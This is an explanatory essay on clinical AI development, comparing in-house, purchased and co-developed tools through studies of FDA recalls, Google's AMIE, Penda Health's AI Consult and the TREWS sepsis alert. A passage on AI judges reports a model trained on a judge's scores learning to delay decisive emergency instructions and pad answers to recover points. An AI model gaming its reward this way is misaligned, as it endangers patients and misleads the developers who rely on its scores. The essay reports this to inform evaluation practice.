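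The length of the answers may explain part of the contradiction. In the breast cancer study, ChatGPT averaged 927 words to OpenEvidence's 322 and came first. In the study by Feng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and came last. Length can't account for OpenEvidence's lead in that study, because OpenEvidence won more often than it lost even when its answer was shorter. The tasks also differed, with one study asking for a full treatment plan and the other mostly for short factual answers. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

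ChatGPT, OpenEvidence, Prof. Valmed and UpToDate are all outside products, so these comparisons do not test a general model against a hospital's own tool. *GastroGPT* comes a little closer, comparing a language model customised for gastroenterology with general models of the time. Blinded experts gave the customised model 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, and the general models 5.6 to 7.8. Those general models now have successors, so this result may no longer hold.

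General models also help hospitals that build their own tools. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How Nebraska Medicine is using AI to build instead of buy*, the health system's digital chief, Michael Hasselberg, says that large companies have already done the expensive work of training models and labelling data, so his staff can build on that work. Penn Medicine did something similar with Chart Hero, a chat tool for exploring patient records. According to a news story in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026), the tools on sale when Penn began could produce only fixed summaries. A supplier has since announced its own chat feature, but Penn's staff had already started using their tool and improving it from feedback.

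This leaves a good argument against training a medical language model in-house, but a much weaker one against building the parts that connect a general model to a ward. With a better model, someone still has to specify which nurse should get an alert. A hospital that keeps those parts separate from the model can switch to a better model later, provided it tests the new combination first.

### Testing and recalling a fixed product

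If a product is the same everywhere, independent evaluators can test it once and every customer can use the result. If it is faulty, the maker can recall it everywhere. If fifty hospitals each adapted a tool, they would need fifty evaluations, and the others might never learn of a fault that one of them found. Purchased software has been tested in large breast-screening trials, which nobody could repeat for each hospital's own version.

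Recalls show how well this works in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI-enabled medical devices through a route called 510(k). The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but doesn't have to test it prospectively on people. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, or 6.3% of those studied. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. Makers began 79 recalls, or 43%, within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

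Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and period of clearance. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too early. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

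A later study makes the link with validation look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. But it was also 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware, against 2.1% for software alone. Some recalls therefore probably had little to do with AI, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for many such features together, missing information about clinical studies was associated with a 39% higher risk of recall, but the range of plausible values included no increase.

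The most interesting finding for co-development is that 12 of the 43 recalled devices had reports of people using them in ways the manufacturer did not expect, more than had any other type of problem. A test on stored images will not find such problems because nobody is using the device. The nurses in Thailand whose photographs Google's system rejected had the same kind of problem.

Hospitals may also learn less from official approval than they expect. The main complaint of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is in its title. The specialists in the breast cancer study rated the certified Prof. Valmed far below ChatGPT, which had no such certification. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that a standard test can't replace evaluation where the tool is used, because treatment protocols differ between institutions and patient populations change. Some suppliers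 agree. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, which publishes UpToDate, told Fierce Healthcare that an external regulator could never check everything, and he pointed to sepsis models that had performed badly after release.

The argument from testing also conflicts with the argument from rapid progress. A supplier can freeze a product so outsiders can test it, or improve it every few months, but each major improvement makes earlier tests less informative. Buyers can't always tell which version they have. Feng and colleagues could identify the OpenEvidence system they tested only by its date, because it had no version number. In Iacono's sample, only seven of 40 studies gave a precise identifier for a model.

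Even so, a recall system gives patients some protection, and public recalls may be better than faults that nobody records. The system depends on a public register, a company that must act and a way to reach every customer. A tool that one hospital made for itself usually has none of these. The recall studies covered only FDA-authorised devices, so they can't show whether homemade tools fail more or less often.

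### Experts whose habits are the problem

People who help design a tool tend to ask for one that suits the way they already work, which may make any faults in that work permanent. Wolters Kluwer's software sometimes interrupts its users deliberately. Before recommending a treatment that could harm a fetus, for example, it may ask whether the patient is pregnant. Fierce Healthcare quotes Bonis calling these prompts "speed bumps". A busy doctor asked what features to include would probably not have requested more questions. But Bonis also said that clinicians and other users sit down with the company's engineers to design its products, so this is hardly an example of outsiders working alone.

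*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by developers at Microsoft, questions medicine's division of doctors into generalists and specialists, which exists because nobody can master the whole field. The developers argue that leading AI models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, and report that the models greatly outperform individual physicians on difficult published cases. A team that designed one tool for family doctors and another for specialists would build the old division into its software. But the developers also ask whether it is fairer to compare the models with one physician or with a whole hospital team, and results on difficult published cases are weak evidence of how the models would perform with ordinary patients.

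Tools built outside have also outperformed local experts without changing how medicine is organised. Google's retinal model detected more sight-threatening disease in Thailand than local specialists did. In the sciences, AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without the laboratory work biologists had relied on.

Insiders can also build their habits into a tool. Duke's sepsis model uses antibiotic orders, so it may help least when no doctor has suspected the illness. Epic's first model also used them, so building the tool elsewhere did not avoid the problem. A supplier's model trained on hospital records picks up the habits of the people who wrote them. Both inside and outside developers can reduce this by training a model on later, independent evidence, such as a biopsy result, instead of on a doctor's first opinion.

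Experts also don't always defend their routines. Duke's clinicians designed most of their software to correct their colleagues' lapses in treatment. An outsider can still ask why a routine exists when the people who follow it have stopped noticing it. A hospital can get this benefit by adding someone from another department or institution to the design team, which costs far less than handing over the whole project. Nobody has measured how often either approach preserves a harmful practice, so this argument relies on examples.

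## The case for local adaptation and the case for independent testing

Many hospitals now combine building and buying. They take a strong general model from a company and change the parts that depend on local practice. Supporters of this approach think it makes sense because a company can train a model far more cheaply than a hospital can, but only the hospital can know certain things about its own wards.

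A hospital can make small or deep changes to an outside tool. Its committees can set the alert threshold, and its technical staff can decide where the output appears on the screen. Doctors and engineers can rewrite the prompts (the written instructions that guide a language model) or connect the model to the hospital's own guidelines. The deepest change is to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which requires patient records as well as engineers. The hospitals that tuned Epic's sepsis model on their past patients did a modest version of this.

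Sheba Medical Center in Israel will give its staff an OpenAI platform that answers clinical questions from published studies and guidelines, with citations, according to PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks' Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026). Sheba will then add its own protocols and policies to the documents the platform draws on, so that the answers match how it practises. The article argues that a hospital needs a model that works from its rules, not a smarter one. That probably goes too far, since a smarter model may also apply the rules better, but no model can use an unpublished protocol until somebody supplies it.

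### What clinicians do in the partnerships

Athni's survey of partnerships between US teaching hospitals and companies groups very different kinds of work as co-development. Some partnerships involve clinicians in the design. At Advocate Health, frontline nurses guided the testing and refinement of a Microsoft tool that turns their spoken observations into chart entries. At Houston Methodist in Texas, emergency physicians helped the company Ambience Healthcare refine a tool that writes clinical notes. Northwell Health's agreement with Abridge, by contrast, mainly puts a documentation product into 28 hospitals. The only results in Athni's article are time savings. For example, a tool that runs on a Microsoft data platform reportedly halved the time UNC Health staff spend on manual chart review. That figure doesn't show whether clinicians' involvement improved the tool.

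Google worked with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, to test the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a Google system that asks patients about their symptoms in a text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 100 patients who had booked urgent care appointments. AMIE ran on Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no extra medical training. The team used feedback from clinical experts and practice conversations with AI-simulated patients to adapt the prompts that lead the model through five phases, from learning why the patient has come to answering last questions.

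Seven physicians from the hospital took turns watching every chat live. They could stop a chat if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause harm, or if the patient asked. They never had to, but in three cases the supervisor stepped in with a clarification or correction, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who graded the diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing their source found no significant difference in quality or safety between AMIE's and those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners. They rated the clinic's plans more practical and more cost-effective.

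Supporters of local adaptation could fairly point to that gap, because practicality and cost depend on the clinic. Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE needs further adjustment on both, and that the right adjustment may vary by place. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, suggest that the clinicians benefited from having worked at the clinic. But the clinicians could also examine the patient, open the health record and read AMIE's chat, so the study can't show how much of the gap local knowledge explains. It had no control group, so it also can't show whether the appointments went better than they would have without AMIE.

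The adaptation also did not extend to the clinic's routine. AMIE had no connection to the EHR, and research staff emailed each transcript to the clinician. Clinicians returned 60 surveys, and in 16 of them they reported that they had not had a chance to read the transcript. In 75% of the other 44, they rated the preparation as helpful. Some clinicians complained that the transcript arrived outside their usual preparation time, so they had to review the same patient more than once. Duke's team dealt with this sort of problem before launch by working with the nurses to decide who would get an alert and when.

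Halfway through the study, AMIE's replies became slow, so the team switched to a faster model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Brodeur and colleagues expected little loss of quality, and their main results combine data from both models. The switch shows how tempting it is to change the model used with local prompts without testing the new one separately.

AMIE is a borderline case of co-development at best. Google had already tested it on actors playing patients when it announced the hospital as a partner for "real-world validation" (Karthikesalingam and Natarajan, 2024, *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation*). The hospital's clinicians mostly supervised and graded a system that already existed. A trial run with ten patients led to no changes in the study protocol. This work was useful, and Google needed it before larger trials, but it was more of a pilot than co-development.

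Mayo Clinic's partnership with Microsoft is more ambitious because it extends to the model itself. In June 2026, Mayo announced that the two would develop a large medical model, with Mayo contributing expertise and de-identified patient data and Microsoft contributing engineering and computing. Mayo will own the model and use it first in its own clinics, and Microsoft plans to offer it to other organisations through its cloud service. The announcement gives no measured results and doesn't describe which decisions Mayo's doctors and nurses will make. This may turn out to be real co-development for Mayo, though not for the other hospitals that use the model.

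### Data, revenue and ownership

These partnerships give hospitals a financial or professional interest in the tools they are testing. Athni lists patient data, intellectual property, revenue sharing and conflicts of interest among the issues partners still have to settle. The terms on data already differ between partnerships. OpenAI will not train its models on Sheba's data, whereas data are one of Mayo's main contributions to its partnership. In the AMIE study, hospital staff removed identifying details from the chats before sending them to Google for analysis.

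Ownership is worth insisting on because it gives Mayo control over how others use its patients' data, but it also means that Mayo will be judging its own product. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* (2026) promises other organisations access once the model has been validated, so a favourable assessment from Mayo's clinics would make sales possible. Microsoft also expects the model to improve Copilot Health, its consumer product. Mayo has other AI products to consider too, including a chatbot for clinicians that its technology arm launched in November (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026, *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making*). None of this shows that Mayo will judge the model too kindly, but a hospital thinking of buying it should want an independent opinion.

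The AMIE study shows how the interests can overlap in one person. Adam Rodman, a physician whom the paper lists at both Google Research and the hospital, helped determine the patients' final diagnoses and was one of two physicians who graded AMIE's accuracy against them. The eight physicians who compared AMIE with the clinic's staff are also among the paper's authors. Hiding the source of each plan should have limited any bias, but it only partly worked. The physicians comparing the plans guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

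### Participation without power

Supporters of independent testing start from conflicts like these. They argue that who checks a tool matters more than who built it, because a hospital that helped make a tool has almost as much reason to like it as the company does. They can also cite critics of participatory design, who doubt that consultation gives people much influence, though those critics want better participation and don't propose testing as a substitute.

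Participatory design means involving the people who will use a technology, or live with its effects, in designing it. It began in the 1970s, when Scandinavian workers helped design the technology for their workplaces. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns against "participation-washing", in which taking part lends legitimacy to a project without changing it. The paper argues that much participation is labour, in which people correct a system's errors and fit it into daily routines, often without pay or recognition. It cites the Duke team's research as an example from healthcare, although Duke's nurses were paid employees.

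Sloane and colleagues describe consultation as brief and occasional, with no commitment to the participants afterwards. Concerns about intellectual property can rule out anything longer. Some city planning authorities require workshops before they grant a permit, but these can turn into a performance that the experts ignore. Sharing control with participants takes long partnerships and a good deal of trust, and Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can combine this with their need to sell the same product everywhere.

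That need to sell widely is a problem for the hospital partnerships, because consultation fits a tool to one setting and the company makes its money by selling it in others without consulting again. Advocate's nurses refined a tool for the way they chart. If Microsoft sells it to a hospital that charts differently, it may serve the nurses there better than a tool no nurse has seen, but it won't have been fitted to their charting.

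*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examines how much power participants get, drawing on 80 research papers from many fields that described their approach as participatory and on interviews with 12 of the researchers. Most projects consulted people about particular settings but left the main design decisions to the developers. Researchers often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money, and some used other people or algorithms as stand-ins for participants. AMIE's simulated patients are stand-ins of this kind. They let a team try many conversations without risk to anyone, but they can't object to the project.

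Even experts with real power may not represent other people's views. In the AMIE study, physicians rated the same conversations higher than patients did on all four points compared, including empathy and how well AMIE understood the patient's concerns. Fewer than half of the patients thought the system seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. A design team of only physicians could easily have concluded that the conversations needed no more work. Consulting the study's patients would also have left gaps, because taking part required a computer and English as a main language. About half of the patients were under 50, while more than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60.

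Birhane, Isaac and colleagues want projects to consider who should benefit most from participation (*Power to the People?*, 2022). Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, co-wrote the paper.

### The designers' reply

Designers who defend participation accept most of this criticism but say it describes participation done badly. Delgado and colleagues suggest asking why a team wants people to take part, who they are, how they will take part and what they may decide. The answers place a project somewhere between consultation and ownership by the participants. People who can only choose among options the developers have already drawn up have little power, however many workshops they attend. Sloane and colleagues also think participation can be made fairer, and recommend asking for consent, paying people for their work, designing each consultation for its setting,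 and keeping a searchable record of design projects in which participation failed.

*Participatory AI* (2025) proposes a framework meant to make AI "answerable to the communities it shapes". Its developers spent about two years on it and argue that older methods of participatory design must change to suit large AI models. For instance, a hospital can adapt a prompt to its own rules, but its staff have no say over what a company's next model learns.

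The Duke case supports the designers on one point. Clinicians there made many of the main design decisions, so they had much more power than participants in most of the projects Delgado and colleagues sampled. But patients at Duke had no comparable role.

The two sides also disagree about why participation matters. Some people value it because they expect it to produce a better tool, and others because they think anyone the tool affects has a right to help shape it. A test can show whether the tool is better, but not whether people have that right. A hospital might therefore owe its nurses a say even if an outside team could build an equally accurate tool without them. Giving nurses a say doesn't show that the tool works, however.

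### When evaluation becomes intervention

AI now does much of the checking of other AI systems, which creates a new problem for teams that test their own tools. One supplier's software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week, far more than clinicians can review. Developers therefore use AI judges, models that grade another model's output against written criteria. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that such a judge helps determine what happens to patients when a team uses its scores to pick a prompt, train the model or decide which notes a doctor will review. The judge doesn't affect care if the team only reads the scores.

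Suppose a doctor tells a patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the software that writes the visit note leaves this out. A judge whose criteria don't cover follow-up advice may pass the note. The team then tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, but that prompt could omit such advice more often. If so, the notes get worse while the scores improve, and the team has no reason to look for the problem. This can happen without any retraining, and without anyone deciding that the judge's scores should determine how the software develops.

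AI judges are particularly poor at noticing what is missing. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs, which did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed, though they were good at spotting added or altered facts. Telling the judges to check for completeness barely helped, but requiring them to search the note for each fact from the conversation improved results somewhat. In another study, researchers trained a model for medical consultations on a judge's scores. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. Its scores fell on physician-written criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. Neither study measured harm to patients.

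A high rate of agreement with clinicians doesn't rule out such failures. If a judge reviews 100 notes, misses five unsafe ones and raises five false alarms, it agrees with clinicians on 90. It has caught 45 of the unsafe notes, or 90%, if there were 50 of them, but none if there were only five. Serious omissions are usually rare, so the second case is the main concern.

Abou Mrad and colleagues conclude that a judge that guides a change must not supply the only evidence that the change worked. They want the team to compare the new version with the one it would replace, on sealed cases that played no part in development. The assessors should not have helped build the judge or choose the version, and they shouldn't know which version they are grading. The team should set the pass mark and the conditions for going back to the old version in advance. Once a team revises its tool in response to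 the results, the sealed cases have become part of development and the team needs new ones. For broad, high-risk changes that are hard to reverse, Abou Mrad and colleagues ask for a prospective test in the clinic.

This affects co-developed tools at least as much as purchased ones, because frequent revision is one of their main attractions. Mayo plans to test and refine its model continuously in its own clinics. Unless it sets some cases aside, it will no longer be able to tell whether the model has improved or has only been fitted to Mayo's tests. A company that tunes a product to its own benchmark has the same problem, and its customers may never see the benchmark's scoring criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise hospitals to ask suppliers where their training labels came from.

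The argument is at an early stage. Abou Mrad and colleagues say their specific requirements still need testing, and 19 of the paper's 66 references are preprints. One of the two senior researchers co-founded a company that develops infrastructure for clinical AI, so he may gain if hospitals demand more oversight.

Human evaluators can change care too, although Abou Mrad and colleagues confine their argument to AI judges. In the AMIE study, patients rated AMIE only after the supervising physician had talked with them straight after the chat, answered questions and corrected any errors. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. The supervision was clearly right for a first trial, but the ratings apply to AMIE together with a physician, and a clinic that used AMIE without one could not count on the same response.

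Independent assessors also need local knowledge. Someone has to know that the missing chest-pain advice matters before it can go into the criteria, and specialists don't always agree on what matters. In one audit that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same 124 consultations, but there was only slight to fair agreement between them on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The assessors must be independent of the people who made the judge and chose the version, but they can work at the same hospital. A large hospital could ask clinicians from another department to grade the sealed cases. A small hospital might have to borrow assessors from a nearby hospital.

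## Whether co-developed tools are used more

Supporters of co-development expect clinicians to use a tool more if they or their colleagues helped to make it. "Use" can mean opening the tool, reading its output, or changing a decision because of it, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another. AI Consult, the assistant that Penda Health developed for its clinics in Nairobi, is a good case because Penda recorded how clinicians responded to two versions of it.

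Penda runs 16 clinics that are open day and night and receive more than 1,000 visits a day. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then work for a year as supervised interns. AI Consult reads the notes they type and warns them about gaps and likely mistakes. It runs on a general OpenAI model that Penda did not retrain. Penda's quality and IT teams built the rest with its electronic records supplier and tested it with clinicians, so the tool is a co-developed application built on an outside model.

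### From a button to a background check

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe both versions in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. In the first, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button in the patient's record and choose what the model should check. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen responses, rated 85 of them 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none that were harmful. Yet clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored advice that was correct and practical. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes the limited uptake to clinicians having to ask for help and the interruption this caused. A button also relies on clinicians suspecting that something may be wrong.

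The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background of every visit. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or medications, and moves to another, the software sends the record so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a check mark and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red brings up a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician doesn't have to change the decision.

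Penda took several attempts to settle when the check should run. It first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Checking after each field gave the advice earlier but created a fault. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while the clinician was typing in the next one, acknowledging the alert set off a check of the half-written text, which could produce another red alert. Penda found this loop in testing, and the engineers removed it.

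Testing also changed the colours. The first design had only red pop-ups, which left no good way to flag moderately important problems. It also showed nothing when the model detected no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. With the green check mark, they knew they could carry on.

Penda defines a red alert in AI Consult by writing instructions and examples into the prompt, rather than by setting a numerical threshold as a sepsis score does. The early prompts produced too many red alerts for details missing from the patient's history. Korom and colleagues accept that these alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too large a change in how clinicians documented visits, so Penda relaxed the rule. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature, because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. After launch,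 Penda also stopped alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which its clinics don't routinely take.

Clinicians who see too many alerts stop reading them, and then the standard behind the alerts has no effect. Still, anyone who worries that experts build their habits into their tools could object to the relaxed rule, since Penda lowered a standard to suit existing practice. Clinicians' ratings improved as Penda revised the prompts. They gave a thumbs down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks and 4% to 7% in later weeks, although they rated only one response in eight.

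Penda's staff went to every clinic to watch clinicians at work and found a serious fault that testing before launch had missed. The advice often arrived too late, because the model's responses slowed sharply as more clinicians used the tool at once. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. Server logs could also have shown the delay, but only someone who knew how quickly clinicians needed the answer would have recognized it as a problem. Penda had already considered speed when it chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models, which might have given better advice on hard cases.

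### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

Once the check ran in every visit, Penda could no longer learn anything about the clinicians by counting the visits in which the tool ran. It instead tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check of at least one category was still red. For example, if a clinician gets a red alert for prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic and removes the drug, the software checks again and will probably return yellow or green. If the clinician acknowledges the alert but keeps the drug, the visit is left in red.

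Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to receive the tool. For the other half it ran in shadow mode, so Penda could calculate how many of their visits would have been left in red. At the start of the first month, the share of visits left in red was between 35% and 40% in both groups, and over the month it was only slightly lower among clinicians who received alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and judged them generally sound. By this measure, most clinicians were not yet acting on the tool, even after several rounds of redesign with clinicians.

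In March Penda began a campaign to change this. At each clinic it named peer champions, clinicians who used the tool well and could coach their colleagues. Managers explained why it mattered, and teaching sessions went through real cases in which a red alert had led to better care. Penda also sent clinicians their left-in-red rates and their decile among peers, which surprised many of them. Some clinicians had been writing up visits after the patient had gone to collect medicine, when an alert could no longer help. Coaches asked them to type during the visit.

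The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of at least one category came back red fell from 45% to 35% among those with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest.

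However, a lower left-in-red rate is not always better. Physicians who later graded a sample of visits found a diagnostic error in 46% of those left in red for diagnosis, compared with 21% of those left in green. Diagnostic errors were therefore more common in red cases, but the physicians saw none in more than half of them. For the choice of tests, the error rates were nearly equal, at 29% of visits left in red and 31% of those left in green. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Ranking clinicians by how often they resolve alerts gives them a reason to follow bad alerts too.

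### The 2025 study and its sponsor

The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 at 15 clinics, where 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but the counts for its two groups add up to 39,579, probably because somebody swapped two digits. The difference doesn't affect the results. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

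From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Errors in history-taking fell by 32%, and errors in the choice of tests by 10%.

These are large effects for a single piece of software, but the physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written down. AI Consult encourages longer notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore come from fuller records of the same care, though that can't easily explain why clinicians with the tool also prescribed the wrong medicine less often. The grading was also noisy, with only fair agreement between two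 physicians on whether the same visit contained an error.

OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and chose the physicians who did the grading. It also supplied the model and advised Penda on the tool's further development. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked at OpenAI and most of the others worked for Penda, so nearly everyone involved had a reason to want good results. Random assignment and blinded grading limit how much this could have biased the main comparison, but they don't reduce possible bias in the explanation of why the tool worked, which is Penda's and OpenAI's own account.

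Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it. Most of the difference came from visits in which the model ran many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time responding to its advice. A busy clinic might not accept longer visits unless patients clearly benefit. Penda and PATH, a global health organisation, set out to measure that benefit in a separate randomised trial.

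### How much was design and how much was management

In February, before the coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, and either difference could have been due to chance. Korom and colleagues give two causes for the improvement after that. Penda had made the tool more reliable, and it had started active deployment, its name for the coaching campaign. OpenAI comes close to crediting management with the whole improvement, reporting that the left-in-red rate dropped once active deployment began.

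The two changes came too close together to separate their effects. Early in February, red alerts did not appear reliably, so some of the poor response came from alerts that nobody saw. The software also did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged red alerts. By March, the clinicians had had a month's practice. The pattern also varied by type of error. Errors in the choice of tests fell by 14% in February and by 10% afterwards.

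Coaching may also have improved care on its own. Penda gave personal feedback on red alerts only to clinicians who had the tool, so the study compares the tool plus coaching with neither. Penda had the same data on the comparison group from shadow mode, and it could have coached those clinicians about their recurring mistakes without showing them alerts. A trial with four groups (alerts, coaching, both, neither) would have separated the effects.

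Penda also had unusual experience in this kind of work. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple rule-based reminders to its electronic records while running other programmes to improve quality. Within a year its clinicians followed guidelines more than 90% of the time, compared with about 40% nationally. Another clinic chain could copy the software but might not have managers who know how to get such results.

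Most plausibly, design and management each solved a problem the other couldn't. Coaching couldn't have helped clinicians act on advice that arrived after the patient had left the room. But with the alerts on the screen, many clinicians still needed a colleague to persuade them that the advice was worth reading. A hospital that buys a finished product can arrange that coaching as well as Penda did, but it would have more trouble changing when the advice appears, because it usually can't rewrite the product's triggers. Penda's own work was also unfinished. In a survey answered by 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool, all 36 said it had improved their care, but several asked for closer agreement with Kenyan guidelines and with the drugs their clinics stock.

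### How clinicians answered the TREWS alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis alert developed by Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) covers two years of its use in five Johns Hopkins hospitals. TREWS raised alerts in 31,591 hospital visits. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of them, and on 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they judged.

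The 89% includes every alert that a clinician dismissed, so it measures how often clinicians responded to alerts, not how often they accepted them. It is still a high figure for a warning that clinicians could ignore. TREWS places an icon in the patient list without interrupting anyone, and a clinician who opens it sees why the alert fired and records whether the patient appears to have sepsis. Before each launch, developers and local clinicians taught the staff, found clinicians who would promote the tool, ran the alert in the background and then tried it with a small group. They used the same model everywhere but set the alert threshold separately for each hospital. Much of this resembles what Penda did, apart from the ranking of individuals.

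In Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Kathleen Blake, an adviser at the American Medical Association, said the researchers attributed the high response to showing clinicians what triggered each alert. Albert Wu, one of the researchers, said that most earlier systems had been wrong much more often than right, and that false alarms undermine confidence. Fewer false alarms are probably the more important reason, because Duke's team deliberately left its scores unexplained and still got its nurses to work with them. A third of TREWS alerts were right, which made them more worth clinicians' attention than most earlier sepsis alerts, whoever built them. The high response may owe more to accuracy than to the clinicians' part in the work.

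Experience with the tool also seemed to matter. Clinicians who had recently judged another alert were 22% more likely to respond within three hours, and so were those who worked in emergency departments. Clinicians were less likely to respond if their unit had received many alerts in the previous day. Experience may not have caused the quicker responses, because people who already like a tool will use it more often.

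Henry and colleagues also found that patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours got their first antibiotic order almost two hours sooner than patients whose alerts were dismissed or unanswered. This doesn't show that answering the alert saved two hours, because doctors who confirm sepsis already believe the patient needs antibiotics and would probably order them quickly anyway, while doctors who dismiss the alert see no such need. No comparison group received a version of TREWS built without clinicians. Two of the researchers and the university were entitled to income from Bayesian Health's licence.

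### Participation and control, studied on their own

Research on ordinary office and business software comes closer to measuring the effect of participation itself. In *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, Jun He and William King (2008) combined 82 studies of projects that involved users to different degrees and concluded that participation was "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". It did more for people's attitudes and behaviour, including their acceptance of a system, than for productivity. An earlier analysis of 25 studies, *The effect of user engagement on system success*, found a moderate positive correlation between participation and the use of a system, and similar correlations with the system's quality and users' satisfaction. If the correlation with use were about 0.3, the usual convention for "moderate", differences in participation would account for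 about 9% of the variation in use.

Even this modest link may overstate the effect of participation. An organisation that consults its staff about new software may also train them better, and people who like a system may be more likely to remember being consulted. He and King also suggest that people may respond well to participation because academics and consultants have praised it so much. They advise project leaders to decide what they want from it. Leaders who want acceptance should get users personally invested in the project, and those who want productivity should make sure that users pass on the knowledge the developers lack. Friendly workshops could increase acceptance without improving productivity.

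Users may also accept a tool more readily if they can overrule it, whether or not they helped to make it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Their earlier work had shown that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. In the first new experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They could use their own predictions or a statistical model's, and they knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate predictions earned a larger bonus.

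Only 32% of people chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. The share was 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions. People who had one of these options also predicted more accurately on average, because more of them relied on the model.

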